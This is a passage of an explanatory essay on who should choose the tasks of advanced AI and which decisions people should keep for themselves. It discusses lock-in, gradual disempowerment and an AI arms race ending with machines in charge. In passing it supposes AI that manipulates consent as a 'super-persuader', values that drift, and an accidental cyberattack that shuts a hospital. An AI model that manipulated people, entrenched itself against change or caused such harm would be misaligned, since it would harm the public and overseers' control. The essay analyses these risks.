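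A small example supports his main point. Suppose 100 people each have a personal agent that must decide whether to contribute to a flood barrier. Each contribution costs the owner 10 and is worth 0.5 to each of the 100 people, or 50 in total. If every agent works only for its owner, each compares a cost of 10 with a return of 0.5 and declines. Each person then misses the net gain of 40 they would have had if all the agents had contributed.

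Zuckerberg could reply that agents would be very good at negotiating binding agreements. If an agreement takes effect only when all 100 owners sign, each agent chooses between a gain of 40 and nothing, so it signs. This is a good reply for a village, but one owner who doesn't want the barrier, or pretends not to, can demand payment for signing, and the other 99 would together pay up to 3,960. If the agreement needs only 99 signatures, whoever stays out gains 49.5 instead of 40, so every agent will try to be the one that stays out. Either agreement also needs someone to make the signatories pay.

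Unanimous agreement among eight billion people is hopeless, so a climate agreement would need an authority that can bind people who refuse to sign. Zuckerberg's answer is more incomplete than wrong, because he doesn't propose to abolish governments. His agents would serve private goals, and somebody else would still have to choose the shared ones.

His method of sharing out computing raises a different problem. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and auction extra computing. Zuckerberg says the auction would direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". Suppose one person bids $10,000 for a block of computing to design a yacht, while 99 others would each pay $50 to use the same block to model floods in their valley. The yacht bidder would win even if the others pooled their $4,950, although the others would win a vote 99 to 1.

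Brandtzaeg objects that auctions reflect purchasing power rather than need. If the yacht buyer has $10 million and the others have $500 each, the buyer is offering a thousandth of their wealth and each of the others is offering a tenth. If the value of money rises with its logarithm, as in the last section, the 99 are together offering to give up about 10,000 times as much wellbeing as the buyer. Voting can also go badly wrong because it ignores how much people care. If the single bidder were a hospital with a dying patient and the 99 wanted a more realistic football game, the auction would produce the better result. The free version would help those who lost the auction only if it were powerful enough for their task.

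### Companies

AI companies already choose many of the tasks, because they decide what to train their models for and which uses to allow. They have the legal right to do this because they own the models, but that isn't a reason for anyone else to accept the results. Several have therefore made promises to humanity as a whole and set up bodies to hold them to those promises.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says its primary duty is to humanity and promises to use any influence it gains over very advanced AI for everyone's benefit. After a restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation owned about 26 per cent of the company and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of its board. Zuckerberg says Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve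 the safety criteria for releasing models and to check each release against them.

These arrangements assume that a few well-chosen people will put humanity first even when doing so costs the company money. That assumption was tested in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and within five days he was chief executive again with a mostly new board. The old board may have been mistaken about Altman, but it had the legal power to remove him and still could not make its decision last. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Meta's founder controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who oversee him.

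If a company promises to benefit humanity and breaks that promise, humanity can't sue. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have legal powers over OpenAI's nonprofit, and they obtained safety commitments before they let the restructuring go ahead. This is real oversight, but those two states have about 40 million residents, or half a per cent of the people OpenAI promised to benefit.

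AI companies know more about their systems than anyone else and can act in days. But their charters are better suited to ruling out tasks than to choosing among them. A duty to benefit humanity forbids building a weapon for a dictator, for example, but doesn't settle whether to work on malaria or Alzheimer's disease.

### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's 2024 essay describes an *entente*, a coalition of democracies that would try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. Its members would secure their supply chains, build quickly and keep advanced chips from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer its benefits to more and more countries in return for supporting the coalition's effort to promote democracy. Eventually even the worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete. Amodei hopes this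 could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Cold War ended and democracy seemed to have won.

The United States already follows the part about chips. In November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A true coalition would be harder to create. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports estimates that American machines account for 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and Chinese machines for 15 per cent. That leaves 10 per cent for everyone else, so other democracies would have a say only if the United States gave them one.

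Amodei assumes that liberal democracy is the right goal for every country. The best argument for this is that voters who regret a choice of task can elect somebody who will reverse it, which matters a great deal if nobody knows in advance what a good future looks like. John Rawls also believed in liberal democracy, but in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he argued that liberal countries should treat some non-liberal ones as equals, provided that they are peaceful, respect basic rights and consult their people. A coalition that used its military lead and its medicines to convert such countries would deny them the respect it claims to stand for.

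Another difficulty is that a coalition of every democracy on Earth would represent a minority of humanity. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which rates political systems, estimated that 72 per cent of the world's people lived under autocracies in 2024, which leaves about 28 per cent in democracies. Amodei could answer, correctly, that autocrats don't represent the other 72 per cent either. A dictator's refusal of the coalition's terms therefore shouldn't count as his people's refusal, and withholding a malaria vaccine from his country would punish people who had no part in the decision.

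The physicist Max Tegmark made a different objection in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that nobody knows how to control such systems, so a race to build them first would most likely end with the machines in charge and no winner. The entente strategy depends on the leading country being able to use its lead to be careful, but a lead of only a few months may leave little time for that.

Democracies can also decay. In his 2026 essay, Amodei warns that governments could turn powerful AI on their own citizens, and he would ban democracies from using it for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda. The warning is sensible, but it weakens the case for giving any group of governments a lasting military advantage. If one member stopped holding fair elections, outsiders could not remove it from the group.

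### The public

Developers have also tried asking people directly. This assumes that a decision is more legitimate if a fair sample of the people it affects helped make it. In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic input to AI, and received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. One winning team, the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to difficult situations, such as a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants explained what they cared about and judged which values were wiser than others. The team reported that 89 per cent thought the result was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

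The grants funded research and did not change OpenAI's models. In 2025 the company went further and asked about 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't. It rejected or postponed others, including one that would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences. There may have been good reasons for caution about that change, but the company decided how much they mattered.

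Anthropic's experiment came closest to letting the public write the rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, which overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

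Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two scored about equally on language and mathematics tests, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, with the largest improvements for disability and physical appearance. It was a research model, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added a principle from the experiment to Claude's constitution, encouraging respect for disability rights. Anthropic's staff largely wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026.

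Participants disagreed about whether the AI should put the common good before individual rights or the reverse, which is the question that matters most for global problems. Anthropic kept only statements that both main groups of voters supported, so neither view made it into the constitution. Leaving the question open is reasonable for a chatbot, but a system that runs a vaccination programme would have to act on one view or the other.

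The Collective Intelligence Project also runs the Global Dialogues, which address the objection that a sample of Americans can't represent the world. Each round asks roughly 1,000 people in more than 60 countries about AI, and the project publishes the data. That is only about 15 people per country, which is enough to give a picture of global opinion but too few to describe opinion in a single country such as Kenya. Developers can use the results to test their models but are not required to.

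All three efforts were mainly about how AI should behave. Nobody asked the participants whether AI should work on malaria before dementia, and no company promised in advance to do what they said. A small sample can acquire real authority, as one did in Ireland. In 2017 a citizens' assembly of 99 people recommended allowing abortion, parliament debated the proposal, and in 2018 about 66 per cent of voters approved the necessary change to the constitution. The assembly's advice became binding because elected representatives and the whole electorate had the final say, but there is no such electorate for a task that affects the world.

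### International bodies

The closest substitute is an organisation of governments, and one has already set and completed a global task. In 1966 the World Health Assembly approved the budget for an intensified campaign against smallpox by a margin of two votes. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported it during the Cold War, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. The decision was legitimate because states consented to it. Many of those states did not let their citizens vote, but few people, if any, would object to the eradication of smallpox.

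Nothing so ambitious exists for AI. The United Nations has created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly approved in February 2026 over American objections. The panel's *Preliminary Report* appeared in July 2026, just before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The second dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities. It also says that governments need evidence to act well, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. The panel gives poor countries access to independent science that they could not easily pay for alone, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can order anyone to do anything.

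The United States and China could do much more, since they have 90 per cent of the computing in the estimates above. However, they govern only about a fifth of the world's people. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start government talks on AI (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Officials held a first session during trade negotiations in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents (Mint's *US-China AI hotline* gives the Chinese account).

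Experts told VOA that before the channel can work, each country would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). A likely example of such an incident is an AI that accidentally launches a cyberattack and shuts down a hospital. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

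Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA noted that the agreement was not in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese summary did promise more cooperation on AI, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that by the end of the month neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

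These talks are about preventing disasters, which rivals find easiest to agree on. Choosing tasks together would be much harder, and the two governments disagree about who should have the authority. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

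### Four criteria

Bostrom and colleagues offer criteria for comparing the five answers without first choosing a political philosophy. They group these criteria under efficiency, allocation, population and process.

*Efficiency* covers fast progress, safety, an orderly transition and the ability to prevent catastrophic failures of coordination. For example, if somebody discovered a cheap way to make a doomsday weapon, stopping everyone from building it might require surveillance and cooperation on a scale never seen before. Personal agents would handle this poorly, because each would leave the work to the others.

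*Allocation* concerns who benefits. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence might kill everyone, she shares the risk, so in fairness she should also share the benefits. Giving everyone a share could become very cheap. They calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5 per cent of it would pay everyone $40,000 a year. It would then matter most that whoever controls the wealth gives away at least a little of it. A very rich state might end poverty everywhere by giving 0.1 per cent.

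This is a reason to worry less about which of the five sets the tasks and more about whether any of them could exclude people entirely. A company or coalition with sole control could do this, but a system with many independent decision-makers is less likely to, because at least one will probably care about the girl in Azerbaijan.

*Population* concerns new beings, especially digital minds that might be able to suffer. People could easily mistreat huge numbers of them without noticing. Cheap copies can distort a sum of everyone's welfare, and they would also be a serious problem for voting. In a town with 1,000 human voters, a rich resident who could run 1,001 loyal copies of an enfranchised AI would control every election. The town could deny votes to minds that deserve them, limit copying, or let people buy power. None of the five answers includes a settled policy on this, and a limit in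 one country would do little good if the copying could move to another.

*Process* concerns how people make decisions. Bostrom and colleagues want decision-makers who are wise, understand the technology and can act quickly. They also warn that AI could undermine familiar sources of legitimacy. Consent normally makes a deal acceptable, but a "super-persuader" might get almost anyone to consent to almost anything. They suggest consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. Zuckerberg's agents could serve as such advisers, provided their owners could trust the company that made them.

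| Who sets the tasks | Efficiency | Allocation | Population | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Good for private tasks, poor for shared ones | Free access, with more for those who pay | Each owner decides | Consent, which a persuasive AI could undermine |
| Companies | Fast and expert, but under pressure to race | Depends on promises and profits | Voluntary policies | A few people decide, with weak outside checks |
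| Democracies | Strong inside the coalition, with a risk of a race outside it | Outsiders get benefits in return for support | Laws that cover members only | Elections, but only for members' citizens |
| The public | Slow, and needs expert help | Can include people who have little money | Digital minds have no seat | Wide participation, so far mostly advisory |
| International bodies | Slow, but best placed to prevent worldwide failures | Every state can make a claim | Could set a worldwide limit on copying | Consent of states, including autocracies |

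Judging by the table, a combination looks better than any single answer. A public assembly could recommend a task, governments could approve and fund it, and a company could do the work under contract. Many countries already build hospitals roughly this way. But there is no body that could approve a task for the whole world and that the countries with the computing power would obey.

### Open Global Investment

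Bostrom has since described a combination that needs no such body. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) considers having one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about everything people can do with their minds. Investors from all over the world, possibly including foreign governments, could buy shares. The model would also reduce the risk that a government seizes the companies or their shares, and strengthen the companies' own governance. A government would set rules for responsible development, perhaps as a partner in the project. Countries could add international agreements where desirable and feasible.

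Bostrom calls the status quo an imperfect version of this model. He says he doesn't hold the model with great conviction, and wrote it out so people could compare it with alternatives such as a new international organisation or a government crash programme. A major advantage is that most of it already exists. Shares, boards and courts have been used for centuries, while a world AI authority would have to work out how to operate as it went. Foreigners who owned part of a leading company would also have less reason to sabotage it or to build a reckless rival.

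But richer people can buy more shares. The poorest half of the world's people own about 2 per cent of its wealth, so if everyone invested in proportion to their wealth, these four billion people would own about 2 per cent of the companies. Governments could buy shares for them. If a Kenyan public fund put $100 million into a company worth $1 trillion, and the company's value then grew 100-fold, the fund's stake would be worth $10 billion, or about $180 for each Kenyan. That would be an excellent investment and some compensation for the risk, but Kenya would have only one vote in 10,000 at the shareholders' meeting if it wanted the company to work on malaria.

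## Which problems should people keep for themselves?

Many arguments for leaving some problems to people rest on doubts about whether AI would solve them well, but three reasons would remain even if a system never made a mistake. People may value the effort of solving a problem themselves, some decisions count only if people make them, and handing over too much could leave people unable to choose differently later.

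### Effort and achievement

Nate Soares wants a ban on advanced AI, but he thinks most of the world's problems would be easier to fix with superintelligent friends. People often object that this would take the point out of life, and he agrees that it could. He thinks a good future would leave people with real decisions, real consequences and chances to fail, though he would still want AI to end senseless deaths and stop a moment's carelessness from ruining a life. He doesn't claim to know exactly what else a good future contains, and he considers all this a goal for much later, after people have got through the most dangerous period of AI development.

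In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" world, in which human effort has no practical use. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, and people need a culture that teaches them to enjoy their leisure. In deep redundancy, even exercise and study become pointless, because tiny robots can train people's muscles while they sleep and an AI can put a new language into their brains.

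One of Bostrom's answers is "artificial purpose", which means taking on challenges that nobody needs to take on, such as climbing a mountain when a helicopter could reach the summit. Such a challenge exists only because somebody wants to attempt it, and they can usually give up. Malaria, unlike these challenges, is bad whether or not anyone enjoys fighting it, and the people who have it can't opt out.

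Some people will want their efforts to make a real difference. Bostrom suggests that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb would spare someone sadness. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* finds this a little gimmicky, which seems fair. Bostrom also argues that people could live meaningful lives by loving and appreciating what is good, without producing any of it. Hammerton considers this a plausible theory of meaning, but notes that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against theories that require people to achieve something.

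Amodei is less worried, noting that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He would happily spend a day getting faster at cycling up a mountain, even though somebody else is much faster. Chess has thrived since computers overtook the best players in the 1990s, which supports his view. But the Go champion Lee Sedol retired in 2019, partly because AI had become "an entity that cannot be defeated". The loss may be worst for people who have built their lives around being the best or being first. A mathematician who has spent ten years on a theorem wants to discover the proof, and can't once a machine has published it.

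Amodei thinks that meaning comes mostly from relationships. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier calls this an emerging consensus and questions it. Bostrom, in a passage quoted by The Independent, suggests that with sufficiently advanced technology, parents might slightly harm their child whenever they did some of the parenting themselves. If so, technology could make people redundant in their relationships too. But many children would probably prefer a clumsy bedtime story from their father to a perfect one from a machine, because they want his company as well as the story.

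None of this could justify leaving a child's disease uncured. Suppose AI could deliver a cure for malaria now, and 10,000 human researchers would need another year to find it. At the current death rate, waiting would lead to about 600,000 deaths, or 60 for each researcher. Refusing an available cure so that scientists can have a sense of achievement is not much better than infecting children for the same reason, and the children have not agreed to either. The argument does justify leaving people to climb mountains themselves, and perhaps asking AI companies to leave people a few theorems that have no practical use.

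### Correct decisions and authorised ones

A decision is *correct* if it gets the facts right, and *authorised* if it comes from people with the right to decide, through a procedure that others have reason to accept. If a mob punishes a man for a murder he did commit, its decision is correct but not authorised. A court's decision to acquit a murderer after a fair trial is authorised, even though it is wrong. An AI might be correct far more often than any court and still have no authority. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund makes the same point about human experts, whose knowledge doesn't by itself give them authority.

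People can give an AI the authority to make some decisions for them. Two companies, for example, could agree to let an AI arbitrate their dispute and to accept its ruling. But permission is not always enough, because some decisions are *constitutive*, meaning that who makes them is part of what they are. If a man lets an AI write and send all his apologies, his wife may reasonably feel that he hasn't apologised.

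Punishment is partly a problem people should keep for themselves. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment expresses condemnation, while a mere penalty, such as a parking fine, does not. Few people would mind a machine issuing parking fines. But a sentence for murder also expresses what a community thinks of the crime, and a machine can't hold that opinion for the community.

Amodei hopes that AI could apply vague legal standards, such as "cruel and unusual punishment", more consistently than biased humans do. He would use it to help judges rather than replace them. This seems right, but the AI's help is very important. If judges give Black defendants longer sentences for the same crime, leaving the decision entirely to humans means those defendants spend extra years in prison. A judge could still explain any departure from the AI's recommendation, then pronounce the sentence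 and answer for it.

With constitutions, adoption seems to matter more than drafting. American officials drafted most of Japan's constitution in about a week in 1946. The Japanese parliament then debated, revised and passed it, and nobody amended it in its first 75 years, though some Japanese politicians still complain that the Americans imposed it. An AI could also write a first draft, if people were free to reject it. Ratification can be more than a formality, as Chilean voters showed when they rejected two drafts, in 2022 and 2023.

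People can delegate less of the work of reconciliation to AI. After apartheid, South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission could grant amnesty for political crimes to people who fully disclosed what they had done. An AI with good records might have found out much faster how someone died, which many families badly wanted to know. But it could not have confessed on the killer's behalf, and only the victim's widow could decide whether to forgive him.

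### Lock-in

People can usually correct a bad decision later if they still have the power to do so. *Lock-in* is a state in which one set of values or institutions becomes very hard to change. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI able to do all human work would make extreme lock-in possible, with institutions able to pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

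Until now, death has limited how long a ruler could keep things the same. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until he died in 1975, and Spaniards voted in free elections in 1977. An AI institution would never need a successor. Its founders could store their values as a digital mind that judges new cases as they would have, and keep copies of it in many places. AI systems could do every job, so no official would have ambitions of their own. If most of the world's economic and military powers also supported the institution, it could watch potential rivals closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons or settling in space.

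The AI systems' values might drift as the systems learn. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests restarting unchanged copies of the original system to decide hard cases, or taking a majority vote among many systems. If each of 11 systems gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about three times in 10,000. But the errors might not be independent, because an argument that persuades one copy to change its values may persuade all 11, in which case voting would not help. A very cautious institution could protect its systems from such arguments by ending progress in philosophy, but that would also prevent it from finding out that its founders had been wrong.

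Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that lock-in is feasible. They accept that few people might want an institution they could never change, and that people might eventually come to similar views about what is good. Some stability would be welcome, such as a lasting ban on weapons of mass destruction. Even a system with a permanent goal of ending malaria need not cause lock-in if it cannot prevent people from changing the goal or switching it off.

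### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of American output for more than a century. Governments need taxpayers to fund them, and they need soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

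AI could remove institutions' dependence on people through a series of sensible decisions, even if no AI seeks power. A company replaces its managers with AI because its competitors have, and an army automates for the same reason. Once most tax revenue comes from AI, the government has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Companies can also spend their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to stop.

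Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, having the state tax AI and share the money, would give the state economic leverage over people who had lost their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes an earlier stage, in which people working without AI compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the teams win because they are more efficient, but their work expresses values that people would not have chosen without AI, important work may drift away from human values while humans still do some of it.

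*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, questions whether everyone would lose power. It argues that people would still own the capital and receive the profits, and that the most powerful people would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if developers had solved alignment. The notes therefore predict that power would end up with a few people. Their rough guess is that either this or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is ten times as likely as all humans losing power to well-aligned systems. They add that handing decisions to aligned AI might be good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

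Owning capital may protect people less than this suggests. *Also very rough response*, a reply to the notes, questions whether index funds would protect them, partly because the economy would be hard to index. Suppose households own everything at first, but their savings grow by 5 per cent a year while the economy grows by 20 per cent, mostly in new companies that their funds don't hold. After 20 years they are about 2.7 times richer but own only 7 per cent of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues mention the historical parallel of English landowners, who lost power to industrialists despite their head start. Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, said in an interview with Rob Wiblin that competition could cause a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned with its owner.

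Another objection, from Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that such scenarios include the feedback that speeds the process up but leave out the feedback that would slow it down, such as organised resistance. This is a fair criticism, because people rarely give up their livelihoods without protest. But a strike works only while an employer needs the strikers, so resistance would have to come early, when the losses might still look small.

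### A test for keeping a problem

Before delegating a problem, people can ask three questions:

1. Is the result *reversible*, or would it be permanent?
2. Is the work purely *technical*, or is some part of it constitutive?
3. Have the people affected *consented*, or would someone impose the result on them?

The first question covers more than physical damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence with no realistic means of ever restoring it. A delegated task is therefore reversible only if people keep the legal power to take it back and enough skill to do it. A hospital that replaced all its surgeons with an AI could cancel the contract, but it would have no surgeons to take over.

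Keeping a problem for people to solve requires the consent of those it affects, just as having AI solve it does. A patient may refuse a cure, but a medical association may not refuse it for her because its members enjoy research. When unanimous consent is impossible, as it is for most laws, an authorised procedure has to replace it.

A bad answer to one of these questions usually means that people should keep only the one decision it concerns and leave the rest of the problem to AI.

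| | Can people reverse it? | What must people do themselves? | Who has to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria gene drive | Probably not, once it has spread | Decide whether to release it | Every country the mosquitoes may reach |
| Peace settlement | The terms, but not the deaths if it fails | Make the promises, and forgive or refuse to | Both sides, including groups outside the talks |
| Tax code | Yes, while people can understand and amend it | Decide who should bear the cost | Voters, through their representatives |

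AI could do nearly all the scientific work on a *gene drive*, including designing it and predicting where it would spread. The difficult step is releasing it. The research project Target Malaria spent years seeking villagers' agreement to its work in Burkina Faso, which included releasing modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. In August 2025 the country's military government ordered the project to stop.

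AI might make the decision to release a drive easier by making it less final. Scientists have proposed "daisy-chain" drives, which should die out after a number of generations, so countries could try one before considering a permanent drive. They would still need a deadline for deciding, because if a drive would halve malaria deaths, about 600,000 more people would die if the vote were delayed by two years.

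AI could help with a peace settlement by drawing possible borders, detecting troops that break a ceasefire and looking for terms both sides could accept. In October 2016, Colombian voters narrowly rejected a peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas. Negotiators revised it, and Congress approved the new version the following month. A good AI might have found the revised terms before the first vote. But the guerrillas would still have had to promise to disarm, because even a correct prediction that they would accept the terms would not have bound them. A temporary ceasefire requires much less commitment, so if commanders on both sides will accept an AI's terms for 90 days, they should begin the ceasefire immediately and negotiate the rest while it holds.

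A *tax code* looks like the easiest of the three to delegate, because a parliament can change it every year. AI could find loopholes, draft the rules and calculate what each household would pay. Legislators should choose how much equality to seek and what to give up for it, and they need to understand the code well enough to change it. They could make the whole code expire every five years unless they renewed it, and refuse to renew any part they couldn't explain to taxpayers.

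The hardest case would be an AI that recommended taxing only data centres. The plan might be efficient, and it would surely be popular. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, it would also remove one of the main reasons governments have to listen to their citizens. People can have influence without paying much tax. Pensioners who pay little income tax often have plenty of political power, because they vote and politicians fear losing. A country that adopted the plan would therefore depend even more on keeping its elections fair.
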